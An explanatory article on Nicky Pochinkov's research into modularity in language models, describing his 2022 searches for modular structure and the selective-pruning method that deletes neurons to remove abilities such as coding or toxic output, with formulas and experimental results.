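# Nicky Pochinkov on modularity and the separability of capabilities in language models

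## Why modularity might help alignment, and the first search for it in 2022

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of distinct parts that do distinct jobs. A car is modular, since a mechanic can change the battery without touching the brakes. It is harder to tell whether a large language model is modular, because any division of work between its parts arises during training rather than by design. Nicky Pochinkov, an independent researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as NickyP, took up the question in 2022. His best-known post, *LLM Modularity: The Separability of Capabilities in Large Language Models* (March 2023), describes an attempt to remove language models' coding ability while keeping their other abilities.

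Pochinkov began this work in the 2022 round of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) with established mentors. His mentor was the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He then continued independently with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks to humanity's future. The fund's grant report, *April 2023* (2023), lists a six-month stipend of $50,000 for him, decided in September 2022.

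### The parts of a transformer

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The models Pochinkov studied use an architecture called the transformer. He started with OPT, a family of models from Meta with the same basic design as OpenAI's GPT models. The smallest, OPT-125M, has about 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is simple enough to describe in full.

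The model first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Twelve blocks follow, each with two layers. The first layer in each block contains twelve attention heads, which move information between token positions. Each head uses the text to compute a weight for each earlier position, then takes a weighted sum of information from those positions. This can carry information about a noun to the pronoun that refers to it.

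The second is the feed-forward layer, or MLP layer, which processes each token position on its own. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, replaces any negative values with zero and maps the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 units in the middle is a neuron, and its value for a given token is its activation. After the last block, a final step called the unembedding converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

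So the architecture divides the model into many parts, but the same heads and neurons are available for every kind of text. It doesn't set aside a region for French or for arithmetic.

### The case for modular models, and what it assumes

The modest argument for modularity is that it makes a system easier to understand. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that someone analysing a modular system can inspect each module separately, then combine the findings to explain the whole. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Modularity*, this matters for alignment because the more modular a system is, the better the chances of understanding its thinking in high-level terms.

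Pochinkov went further in the March 2023 post, hoping for modules that people could extract from different systems and mix and match. He cared most about goals. If some part of a model were dedicated to holding its goal, people could replace that part with one holding the best available goal, without rebuilding the model's knowledge and skills.

He credited Lucius Bushnaq's work on modularity as the inspiration. Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin had been studying the subject since the 2022 AI Safety Camp, also with Wentworth as mentor, and McDougall (2022), in *Selection Theorems*, gathered their posts into a series. They started from a puzzle that Wentworth had raised: evolution produces modular things, such as organs, while machine learning, including genetic algorithms that imitate evolution, mostly does not. The leading explanation in biology was that environments change in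 modular ways, so that a creature able to adapt one part at a time has an advantage. Bushnaq's team drew a connection to goals. People seem, at least from the inside, to keep what they want somewhat apart from what they believe and how they plan. If artificial agents did likewise, their goals might be submodules. If they didn't, then knowing what selects for modularity might let developers train agents whose goals were separate, and so easier to modify and control. (The Long-Term Future Fund backed this line of work too, with $125,000 for the three of them in May 2022.)

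All of this depends on the large assumption that goals are localised. A model trained to predict text may have nothing that should be called a goal. If it does have one, the goal could be spread across most of its layers, or it could belong to whichever character the model is imitating at the moment, a possibility Pochinkov left open. Human introspection about reasoning is weak evidence about how a transformer works. In March 2023, Pochinkov acknowledged that he had not yet made direct progress on distinguishing "tasks" from "goals" in language models.

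He was able to study a narrower property, which he named separability. It is the degree to which different parts of a model are separately responsible for different tasks. Separability is only one form of modularity. A network might have one module for grammar and another for recalling facts, and use both for every subject. It would then be modular, but there would be no way to remove its knowledge of one subject alone. Finding that coding is separable would also leave open whether the model has any goal to separate. But if even coding could not be separated from everything else, it would be hard to take the idea of swapping out goals seriously.

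### Two measures that did not carry over

Pochinkov's first results appeared on 8 September 2022 as *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*. The hypothesis was that large networks might be modular by default, with larger ones more modular than smaller ones. Testing this required a measure of modularity, and the obvious candidate came from graph theory.

Filan and colleagues treat a network as a graph. Every neuron is a node, and the absolute value of the weight between two neurons gives the strength of the edge joining them. An algorithm then sorts the nodes into groups (twelve, in their main experiments), looking for strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. The score for the result is the normalised cut:

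$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the weights of all the edges at each neuron in the group. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the score for twelve groups ranges from 0, when no edges connect the groups, to 12. Small untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4. Since uneven weights alone can lower the score, Filan and colleagues also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

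Training usually made networks more clusterable than they were at the start, and the large image classifiers in the study were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. The effect was not dramatic, however. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* replaced an earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which describes its own trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". There was also some evidence that the clusters were related to separate jobs. Filan and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of unrelated images, a task well suited to having a different part of the network handle each image. Compared with their shuffled copies, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained on matching pairs, though their raw scores were no better.

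These were all feed-forward networks and image classifiers, whose connections stay fixed after training. In a transformer's attention layers, the strength of the connection between two positions depends on the text, and the number of positions grows with the text's length. Pochinkov found no good way to choose the size of the graph. A single token gives attention no other positions to draw on, so its characteristic behaviour disappears, and any cut-off above one token is arbitrary. A reader who commented on the post doubted the measure even for plain feed-forward networks. Graph theory adds up connections as if all nodes were alike, but two neurons can carry nearly the same feature with opposite signs, in which case two strong connections mostly cancel out. The commenter suggested first re-describing each layer in terms of features that don't overlap.

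Pochinkov's other idea was to look for a "tight pass". If one module finishes its work and sends only a summary to the next, information should pass through a narrow point somewhere in the network. Singular value decomposition can in principle find such a point. It breaks down the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, into independent directions, each with a size. The number of directions with nonzero size is the width of the passage.

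The residual stream spoils this for the model as a whole. Writing $a_0, a_1$ for the first attention layers and $m_0$ for the first feed-forward layer, and leaving aside some rescaling steps, *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* gives the output as

$$x + a_0(x) + m_0\big(x + a_0(x)\big) + a_1\big(x + a_0(x) + m_0(x + a_0(x))\big) + \dots$$

The lone $x$ at the front causes the problem. It adds the input directly to whatever the layers compute, so a bottleneck inside the layers may not show up in the output.

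He therefore examined layers of OPT-125M one at a time, without the residual connection. Attention layers showed no clear narrowing on either 2 or 34 tokens. Feed-forward layers did, with about 1,240 nonzero directions for 2 tokens and about 9,200 for 34. These low counts may only reflect the fact that feed-forward layers set negative neurons to zero, so their width can't exceed the number of neurons active on the input tokens. Longer inputs were impractical. The 34-token run took around twenty minutes, compared with five seconds for 2 tokens, and Pochinkov estimated that a test at the full possible width would need about 1.4 terabytes of data. He concluded that the method gave no particular hint of modularity.

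### Comparing activations on ten texts

After setting aside both structural measures, Pochinkov looked at what the model does when it processes different kinds of text. A talk at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had given him the hypothesis to test that a language model uses the context to select a "mind state" to simulate, then simulates it to predict the next token. If that is roughly right, different mind states might use different parts of the network.

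He chose ten texts, by his own account more or less on a whim: four recent articles from the news site Vox, three machine-learning papers and three snippets of code (two from the Linux kernel and one from the web framework Angular). He cut each to 512 tokens, ran it through the model and saved the vectors at every layer. To avoid relying on a single word per text, he took ten positions near the end of each, which gave 100 vectors per layer. He compared these by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. He did this for both the output of the attention layer alone and the residual stream after the whole block.

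In OPT-125M, the attention outputs for all the texts were much alike in the first layer, then became less similar. Towards the end, the outputs formed similar groups for texts of the same kind, notably the machine-learning papers and the Linux code. In the last layer all the outputs became more alike again, but those for texts of the same kind were still visibly closer to each other. The residual stream followed a smoother version of this pattern, in which similarity between categories slowly fell and similarity within them rose noisily.

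OPT-2.7B, which is about twenty times larger and has 32 blocks, behaved similarly, except in a stretch of middle layers where even vectors from the same text had little in common. Pochinkov also plotted single coordinates of the residual stream from layer to layer. In the larger model, coordinate 13 separated the texts very clearly, while coordinates 69 and 256, which he thought more typical, separated them only vaguely. He found few clean separations in the small model.

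He judged that there could be some modular structure here and that the evidence was not strong either way. One reason was that the similarity seemed to follow subject matter more than style. The four Vox articles share a house style but had little similarity to one another, which is hard to explain with a theory about mind states. Part of the pattern could come from simple mechanisms such as induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so a vector close to zero counts as much as a very large one.

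A more basic problem is that one would expect similar vectors with or without modules. Any competent text predictor has to represent two kernel files more similarly than a kernel file and a news article, and it could do so using exactly the same heads and neurons for kernel files and news articles.

Bushnaq's comment on the post suggested a way to close this gap. If each layer acts only on particular subspaces of the residual stream, then texts that land in different subspaces must use different layers and heads. But in that case, he asked, why not just record which attention heads and MLP layers have unusually high or low activations on each topic? This would show the modules directly, much as a brain scan shows some regions lighting up for pictures and others for sounds. He added that this method would work only for modules divided by topic, and would miss modules that handle successive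 steps in processing the same text.

Pochinkov agreed that this was the main idea and replied that he had had the brain-scan analogy in mind, though his method had not followed it as well as he would have liked. He had already looked at individual heads in OPT-125M and had not found them better for telling the categories apart. Heads in the same layer mostly had activations of similar size whatever the text, and usually one bright coordinate stood out. He wrote that he still struggled to see how residual streams could form modules at all. He later added an appendix using a version of the similarity measure that keeps the vectors' relative lengths, and the results were much the same.

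The more lasting part of the post was a proposed test of success, which was to remove every part of OPT except those responsible for one kind of output, such as code, and then give the model a passage of Shakespeare. If the part that handles coding is separate, the model should continue the passage with code. Pochinkov noted that tampering with the unembedding could force code-like output while the layers beneath still processed Shakespeare as before, so a convincing version of the test would have to remove that processing itself. The test improved on everything he had tried that summer because it intervenes on the model and measures what the model can still do. Six months later he published a version that deleted neurons according to how differently they activated on code and on other text.

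## How the pruning method finds and removes a capability

Pochinkov's method requires a trained model and two samples of text, one representing the ability to remove and the other the abilities to keep. He introduced it in the March 2023 post. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) gave the method exact formulas, named it selective pruning, and called the two samples the forget dataset and the retain dataset. In their main experiments, the forget dataset was code from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The retain dataset was the Pile, a large public collection of mixed English text that also contains some code.

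Selective pruning is a kind of machine unlearning, which means removing a trained model's knowledge or ability without retraining it from scratch. Researchers in that field mostly want to erase the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's private data. Pochinkov and Schoots wanted to erase a whole skill, and to learn along the way how skills relate to each other inside a model. The procedure is a loop:

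1. Run the model on both datasets and record how strongly each neuron activates.
2. Score each neuron by how much more it matters for the forget dataset than for the retain dataset.
3. Delete the few per cent of neurons with the highest scores.
4. Measure how well the damaged model still predicts each kind of text.
5. Return to step 1 with the damaged model.

The loop only runs the model forwards, without computing gradients, and Pochinkov and Schoots did all their experiments on one consumer graphics card. They calculated the scores from samples of 100,000 next-token predictions, drawn from texts of at most 1,000 tokens. Larger samples made the pruning more precise but slower. Swapping the two datasets makes the method remove general ability and keep code, which is the direction needed for Pochinkov's proposed Shakespeare test.

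### Scoring a neuron

The score relies on Pochinkov and Schoots's assumption that a neuron's activation defaults to zero when the text contains nothing relevant to it. If so, a neuron whose activation is often far from zero on code probably helps the model process code. Feed-forward neurons fit this assumption well, since their activations cluster around zero. An attention neuron is one coordinate of an attention head's output before the model projects it back into the residual stream. These neurons fit the assumption less consistently, because most have activation distributions that peak at zero, but some have a long tail or two separate peaks.

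Write $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for a neuron's activations at the $N$ tokens of a dataset, and $\bar z$ for their average. Pochinkov and Schoots define four measures of the neuron's importance to the dataset:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{freq} &= \frac{\text{number of positive } z_i}{N} \\
\text{abs} &= \frac{|z_1| + \dots + |z_N|}{N} \\
\text{rms} &= \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 + \dots + z_N^2}{N}} \\
\text{std} &= \sqrt{\frac{(z_1-\bar z)^2 + \dots + (z_N-\bar z)^2}{N}}
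\end{aligned}
$$

The four measures of a neuron's importance are the frequency of positive activation, the mean absolute activation, the root mean square and the standard deviation. They can rank the same neurons differently. Suppose one neuron takes the value 5 on 2% of tokens and is otherwise zero, while another takes the value 0.5 on 20% of tokens and is otherwise zero. Both have a mean absolute activation of 0.1. By frequency the second neuron is ten times as important, but by root mean square the first is about three times as important (0.71 against 0.22), because squaring gives large values more weight. The standard deviation ignores any constant offset, so by that measure a neuron that always has the value 3 would have zero importance.

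In the 2023 post, Pochinkov scored feed-forward neurons by how often they activated. This suited OPT, whose feed-forward layers set negative values to zero, so that a neuron is either on or off. Attention neurons have no such cut-off and take both negative and positive values, so counting the positive ones reveals little. For these he tried the standard deviation, the mean absolute activation and the mean of the square root of the absolute activation. The last two performed similarly, and much better than the standard deviation. Pochinkov and Schoots later preferred the mean absolute activation for both kinds of neuron because it did well most reliably.

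Whichever measure one picks, the score is a ratio:

$$
\text{Score}(n) = \frac{\text{Importance}(D_{\text{forget}},\,n)}{\text{Importance}(D_{\text{retain}},\,n) + \epsilon}
$$

A neuron with a mean absolute activation of 0.40 on code and 0.05 on the Pile would score about 8, so it would be a good candidate for deletion if the aim is to remove coding. A neuron with 0.40 on both would score about 1. It would be a poor candidate, however useful it was for code, because deleting it would probably hurt everything else as well.

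The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and keeps the method from wasting deletions on neurons that are barely active on any text. A neuron that averages 0.0005 on code and 0.00001 on the Pile has a raw ratio of 50, but with $\epsilon$ at 0.001 its score falls to about 0.5. The example supplied with an early code package for the method, PyPI's *Seperability*, also sets $\epsilon$ to 0.001. A public log of Pochinkov's runs, Weights & Biases' *Bpas992's workspace*, lists the same value for feed-forward neurons and 0.0001 for attention neurons.

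(Anyone reimplementing the method should work from the formula above. Pochinkov and Schoots also print it as pseudo-code, but there the two datasets have changed places, and a programmer who copied it literally would delete the neurons worth keeping.)

A neuron's influence on the rest of the model depends on its output weights as well as its activation, but those weights are the same for both datasets, so they cancel out in the ratio. A high score only shows that a neuron is more active on code, not that it helps the model predict code. The same gap between correlation and use weakened Pochinkov's 2022 comparison of activations, but here deleting the neurons tests whether the model uses them. The method also depends on single neurons being the right units to delete, and *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) later raised the concern that skills may not be located in particular neurons at all.

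### What deletion removes

Deleting a feed-forward neuron means setting its input weights, input bias and output weights to zero. In OPT-125M, each neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so deleting one sets 1,537 parameters to zero. The model's twelve layers have 36,864 feed-forward neurons in total, and a 2% pruning step removes 737 of them.

The method ranks neurons from all layers together, so a step can select many more from some layers than from others. In one logged run on Pythia-6.9B, a 32-layer model from the research group EleutherAI, the last recorded step selected 10,485 feed-forward neurons, including 3,480 in the second layer and only 19 in the final one.

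In an attention head, the method changes the value and output weights, which determine what information the head collects and how it writes the result to the residual stream. It leaves unchanged the query and key weights, which determine how much each position attends to each earlier one. To delete an attention neuron, Pochinkov and Schoots remove the matching row of the value weights, the value bias entry and the matching column of the output weights. The head still attends to the same positions but collects one fewer number. Pochinkov acknowledged in 2023 that by ignoring the query and key weights he would probably miss mechanisms such as induction heads, which depend on where a head attends. He labelled that machinery "general" and left it for later.

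He also tried scoring whole heads by the mean or median score of their neurons, and rotating each head's neurons with singular value decomposition before scoring them, which made little difference.

The method does not change the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, or the unembedding. Changing them could effectively ban particular words, and a word common in code may be needed elsewhere. The method also does not delete coordinates of the residual stream. The stream represents information differently from layer to layer, so a fixed coordinate is unlikely to correspond to one task throughout.

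Setting a deleted neuron to zero makes sense if zero is its resting value, but it may do extra harm for attention neurons that rest at other values. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, distinguish two ways deletion could hurt a model. The model loses the information the neuron carried, and later layers receive a value unlike those they received in training, which acts as noise. The loss of information is unavoidable, but a better replacement value might reduce the noise.

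Pochinkov and colleagues compared four values to replace a deleted neuron's activation: zero, the neuron's mean, a value from running the model on another input, and the neuron's most common value (its "peak"). To find the peak, they sorted the neuron's activations into narrow bins and took the middle of the fullest bin. They then deleted randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10%. With half of them deleted from Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% using peaks, 49.7% using means and 48.0% using zeros. Using values from other inputs, it fell to between 18% and 27%.

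Using the peak as the replacement value did the least damage in most cases. In an image classifier, the choice between peak, mean and zero made no significant difference, and in the language model RoBERTa, with 90% of the attention neurons removed, zero scored 11.2% and the peak 6.4%. The gap between zero and the peak is usually a few points, so zeroing is a reasonable default, although it probably exaggerates somewhat how much the remaining abilities depended on the deleted neurons. Pochinkov and colleagues chose their neurons at random, so they didn't test whether a different replacement value would make selective pruning more selective.

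### Why the pruning goes in small steps

Deleting one part of a model can change what the others do, which is a problem for the quicker approach of scoring the neurons once and deleting as many as desired. Pochinkov noted in 2023 that when he removed the part doing a task, a "backup" part often seemed to take over.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it prompts to complete with a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. To measure each layer's importance, they first calculated how much its output directly raised the score of the most likely next token. Then they replaced that output with output from other prompts and checked how far the token's score fell.

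For most prompts and layers, replacing a layer's output did less harm than losing its direct contribution would, even though later layers may also rely on that output. In the examples, disabling an attention layer (layer 18 in one case) made attention layer 20 contribute much more, which made up for part of the lost contribution. Other attention layers hardly changed. Some feed-forward layers that had been lowering the token's score now lowered it less.

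All of this happened without any further training. McGrath and colleagues also could not attribute it to dropout, because DeepMind had not used dropout on this model. Dropout switches off random units during training, which might encourage a network to develop backups.

If the same thing happens among neurons, scores computed on the intact model go out of date once deletions begin. Backup neurons for coding may be quiet at first, with unremarkable scores, and become active only after the main ones are deleted. Measuring activations again after each step could reveal them. The evidence for backups concerns whole attention layers and the recall of facts, so it supports this reasoning only by analogy. The practical benefit of repeated measurement was also modest. When Pochinkov and Schoots compared the two approaches on OPT-1.3B, one-step pruning did as well or slightly better at light pruning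 levels. It fell behind only at heavier levels, where deleting more neurons sometimes made the model better at code again.

They therefore deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time, until none were left after 50 steps. Deleting them all is useful for studying a model, but to keep the model usable, one would stop once the retained ability had fallen by some maximum amount or the unwanted ability had fallen far enough. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024), which applied selective pruning to Mistral 7B, stopped at a set drop in accuracy.

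### Turning the results into a number

Plotting performance on the retained task against performance on the removed task after each pruning step gives a pruning trajectory. If both are fractions of their starting values, the intact model is at (1, 1) and a model that can no longer do either task is at (0, 0). Deletion that harmed both tasks equally would trace the diagonal between these points. Perfectly selective deletion would reduce performance on the removed task to zero before affecting performance on the retained one, so the trajectory would follow two edges of the unit square.

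Pochinkov's summary score in 2023 used the area under this curve, on a scale where the diagonal scores 1.0 and the two extremes score 0 and 2. (The area under the diagonal of a unit square is one half, so this scale doubles the ordinary area.) The separability percentage is the distance from the diagonal:

$$
\text{separability} = 100 \times |1 - \text{area}|
$$

An invented run with four steps shows how this works. The last column gives the difference between how far the two abilities have dropped.

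| Step | Retained ability | Removed ability | Gap between the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 points |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 40 points |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 50 points |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 35 points |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 points |

Put the retained ability on the horizontal axis and join the points with straight lines. The doubled area of each strip is its width times the sum of its two heights:

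$$
0.1 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.385
$$

Separability is therefore 61.5%. Swapping the axes would change the area to 1.615 but not the percentage. Because the formula drops the sign, a run that mostly destroyed the ability it was meant to keep could also score 61.5%, so readers need to see the curve as well as the percentage.

The diagonal is also a questionable zero point, because deleting neurons at random may not hurt both tasks equally. If code were the more fragile ability, the curve for random deletion might pass through (0.6, 0.4) on its way to (0, 0). That curve has an area of 0.8 and so a separability of 20%, even though no neurons were targeted. Pochinkov ran a baseline in which he deleted the same number of neurons at random, and he recognised that a better score would measure the distance from it, but he reported the unnormalised score.

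Another weakness is that the area covers the whole curve, including models too damaged to be useful. In the invented run, nearly two thirds of the score comes from the part of the curve where the model has already lost at least 30% of the ability it was supposed to keep. Someone who wanted a working model without coding skills would care only about the first step or two.

Pochinkov and Schoots switched from the area to the largest gap between the two drops at any step. In the invented run this is 50 points, reached at step 2. The gap is easier to interpret and isn't affected by the final collapse, but it doesn't show how much performance is lost elsewhere. A drop of 50% on code with no loss elsewhere has the same gap as a drop of 80% with a loss of 30%, though only the first is close to the desired result. The gap also isn't normalised against random pruning, whose best gap depended on which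 of the two tasks they were removing.

Either summary is only as good as the performance measure it uses, which in most of these experiments was next-token accuracy, or how often the model's top guess is the token that comes next. Pochinkov regarded this as a proxy, because people want models to do more than guess tokens, and a small change in prediction can accompany a large change in what a model is able to do. Much of the accuracy also comes from easy tokens such as commas, line breaks and "the". He added a "Skip50" version, which ignores the 50 most common tokens, and a looser version that counts a guess as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten. He noted that the Skip50 figures in the 2023 post are flawed because he switched to similar datasets after compiling the list of common tokens and did not recompile it, but he believed that the results were still qualitatively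 right.

Code in the retain dataset probably biased the 2023 results in the other direction, making coding look less separable than it was. About 10% of the Pile is code, so a model that lost all its coding ability and nothing else would still get that tenth wrong, which would lower its measured general ability. The overlap also affects which neurons the method removes, because a neuron used only for code is somewhat active on the Pile and so gets a lower pruning score. Pochinkov and Schoots dealt with most of the problem by leaving out text labelled as coming from GitHub, and expected a more thorough clean-up to raise separability slightly further.

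## What the pruning experiments found

Pochinkov's 2023 experiments used OPT and Galactica, a model family that Meta built for scientific text, at sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. He first tried to separate code from general text, then tried the harder task of separating Python from code in general.

### Code, general text and Python

Pruning separated coding ability from general text ability fairly well. In Pochinkov's better runs, separability reached about 65–75% in the larger models and 45–65% in the smaller ones. The area under the pruning trajectory was typically 0.3 to 0.7 when he kept only code and 1.4 to 1.7 when he kept general text, which corresponds to separability of anywhere from 30% to 70%. The results weakly supported his prediction that larger models would be more modular. He expected at most a slight further increase in OPT-175B, the largest model in the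 family.

Model size mattered much more for Python. Its separability from other code rose from under 10% at 125 million parameters to 25–35% at 6.7 billion. In the smaller model, targeted pruning did hardly better than deleting neurons at random. Low separability is unsurprising because Python shares most of what a programmer has to know with other languages. The increase with size may mean that a larger model can dedicate some neurons to what is specific to Python, while a small one has to use the same neurons for every language. Pochinkov interpreted it as a possible increase in modularity and called for more research.

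Removing code was sometimes easier than keeping only code. Even the larger models seemed to reach a limit when Pochinkov tried to keep only code, perhaps because code contains many comments in ordinary English. The difference was clearest when he pruned only attention neurons, which worked much better for removing code at every model size. This complicates the Shakespeare test he had proposed in 2022, which requires a model with everything except code removed.

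Performance also fell unevenly. After several steps of decline, deleting more neurons sometimes markedly improved a model's performance, and Pochinkov thought some of these improvements were too clear to be noise. The score that qualifies a neuron for deletion normally falls as the highest-scoring neurons are removed, but at some points it rose sharply, which means that neurons with unremarkable scores had become much more specific to the unwanted task.

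He tentatively suggested that some feed-forward neurons suppress concepts. If pruning happens to delete the neurons that suppress code, the model can use its stored information about code again. The weaker suppression that McGrath and colleagues later saw in some feed-forward layers is consistent with this explanation. If he is right, a poor score partway through pruning does not mean the model has lost the ability.

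### What a removal costs

Pochinkov and Schoots presented selective pruning in *Dissecting Large Language Models* at a 2023 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. For the longer 2024 paper, they tested it on more models, including the text models Pythia and RoBERTa and an image classifier.

Pochinkov and Schoots could prune OPT-6.7B to cut its accuracy on code by about 80% of the starting value, but this also cut its accuracy on the Pile by about 20%. When they stopped at a 5% drop on the Pile, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. OPT-1.3B starts by predicting about 70% of code tokens and 51% of Pile tokens correctly. With those starting accuracies, the heavier pruning would leave 14% on code and 41% on the Pile, and the lighter pruning would leave 46% and 49%. So the heavier pruning ruins the model's code but noticeably harms everything else, while a model pruned lightly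 enough to stay useful still predicts nearly half the tokens in a program.

The results look more favourable when measured by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing between, so it also reflects how much probability the model gives the right token when its top guess is wrong. In the same model, perplexity on the Pile doubled when perplexity on code rose 64-fold.

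Results depended heavily on which abilities Pochinkov and Schoots tried to separate. Python was again harder to separate from code than code was from the Pile. Recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising the other classes of image. They also removed single classes from a classifier of small pictures. After they removed "rocket", a far narrower target than programming, the model identified no rockets, and its accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%.

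Pochinkov and Schoots also tried the method on toxic language and compared it with task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a model to produce toxic comments, then subtracts the change in weights from the original model. Pochinkov had disliked this approach in 2023 because using it on a very capable system would mean first training that system to behave as badly as possible. For a fair comparison, they pruned GPT-2 Large until its perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5, the same increase that task arithmetic had caused, which required removing 6.5% of its attention neurons.

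| Model | Toxic outputs before | Toxic outputs after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, task arithmetic | 4.8% | 0.8% | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| GPT-2 Large, pruned | 3.5% | 0.3% | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, pruned | 1.5% | 0.0% | 7.90 | 7.94 |

Pruning was at least competitive, but the counts are small. Each GPT-2 figure comes from 1,000 comments generated from the same prompt, and pruning reduced the number of toxic comments from 35 to 3. Llama 2 so rarely produced anything toxic from that prompt that Pochinkov and Schoots had to find another.

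Llama 2 lost very little general ability in the first pruning step, which deleted 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. But a second step of the same size could reduce that score to zero, well below what guessing would earn, and raise the model's perplexity above 100,000. This happened only when the researchers pruned feed-forward neurons. They suspected that the second step had deleted a few "critical neurons" with very large activations, which affect the rescaling that the model applies between layers. A score that compares activity on two datasets does not detect this problem, because a neuron can be somewhat more active on toxic text and still be indispensable for all text.

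### Whether feed-forward layers are specific and attention is general

The broadest claim in Pochinkov's 2023 post was that feed-forward layers are more specific to particular tasks, while attention heads process information in a way that serves many tasks. In OPT-1.3B, pruning feed-forward neurons separated code from the Pile best, pruning both kinds of neuron came second, and pruning attention neurons did worst. The scores also supported this, since a few feed-forward neurons in OPT were far more active on code than on the Pile, while attention neurons showed no such sharp division. He also thought early attention layers were more general than later ones. He warned that his fuller account of how the two kinds of layer work together was particularly likely to be wrong.

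Pochinkov and Schoots tested the difference on four families of models. They removed code while trying to keep the Pile, and recorded the largest gap between the two drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

The advantage of feed-forward neurons is large in OPT, moderate in RoBERTa and Galactica, and absent in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots describe feed-forward pruning as marginally more effective in Pythia, but these numbers do not support that. It was slightly ahead (38.7 against 37.4) in a separate comparison that used 20 pruning steps and a looser measure of accuracy. There is almost no difference in Pythia in either comparison, so the advantage does not hold for all transformers.

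Pythia was also less separable overall. Pochinkov's logs on Weights & Biases include runs that pruned the feed-forward layers of Pythia-6.9B to remove its coding ability. These runs scored between 34% and 44% on the 2023 scale, well below the best results for OPT and Galactica. They used a version of the Pile without its GitHub code, which should have made separation easier.

Pochinkov and Schoots proposed that dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, explains the difference. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa were trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, and Pythia with none. In OPT and Galactica, dropout acted on the feed-forward layers. They suggested that dropout makes the neurons it acts on more specific to one task, and that adding it to attention neurons might have the same effect. In support, they cited an experiment by Edoardo Pona in which dropout suppressed superposition,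 the packing of several features into the same neurons. But they had expected dropout to encourage backups, which would make an ability harder to remove. Because their explanation reverses that prediction, it needs a fresh test.

Of the properties they list, only dropout sets Pythia apart from the other three families. Its feed-forward layers use the same activation function as those of Galactica and RoBERTa, and it has bias terms, as OPT and RoBERTa do. But only one family lacks dropout, and the families differ in other ways, such as their training text. OPT and Galactica also have the same dropout rate, yet the difference was 31 points in OPT and only 11 in Galactica. And Pythia's attention neurons were the most separable of the four, which dropout in feed-forward layers does not obviously explain. A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use dropout.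 Pochinkov and Schoots hoped that such work would lead to networks built to be more modular. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) later pursued that aim with a different method.

The comparison may also understate how specialized attention is. In a feed-forward layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron is a natural unit. An attention neuron's value passes straight into another matrix, and the model could mix the neurons of a head together without changing its output. If the skill-specific parts of a head are mixtures of neurons, deleting neurons one at a time would make attention look more general than it is. Deleting whole heads doesn't solve this problem, since it gave gaps of only 15 to 19 points in OPT, Galactica and Pythia.

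### Rotating the attention neurons

Pochinkov suspected in 2023 that neurons were the wrong units for attention, and tried to fix the problem with singular value decomposition. A head's value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ affect the result only through their product, so he could replace the pair with any other pair that has the same product. He decomposed the product and divided the singular values equally between two new matrices:

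$$
W_O W_V = U S V^{\top}, \qquad W_V' = \sqrt{S}\,V^{\top}, \qquad W_O' = U\sqrt{S}
$$

The directions that the new attention neurons read from are at right angles to one another, and so are the directions they write to. Switching to these neurons hardly changes the model, with OPT-1.3B's accuracy on code going from 70.457% to 70.456%. Pruning the new neurons separated code about as well as pruning the original ones, or perhaps slightly worse. It should have separated code better if skills lay along the new directions.

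This surprised Pochinkov, who considered two explanations. One was that the decomposition is fragile, because a little noise can freely rotate the directions of two nearly equal singular values, so the decomposition may not return the directions the model uses. The other, which he leaned towards, was that the model already computes along its individual neurons, so any rotation moves away from the right units.

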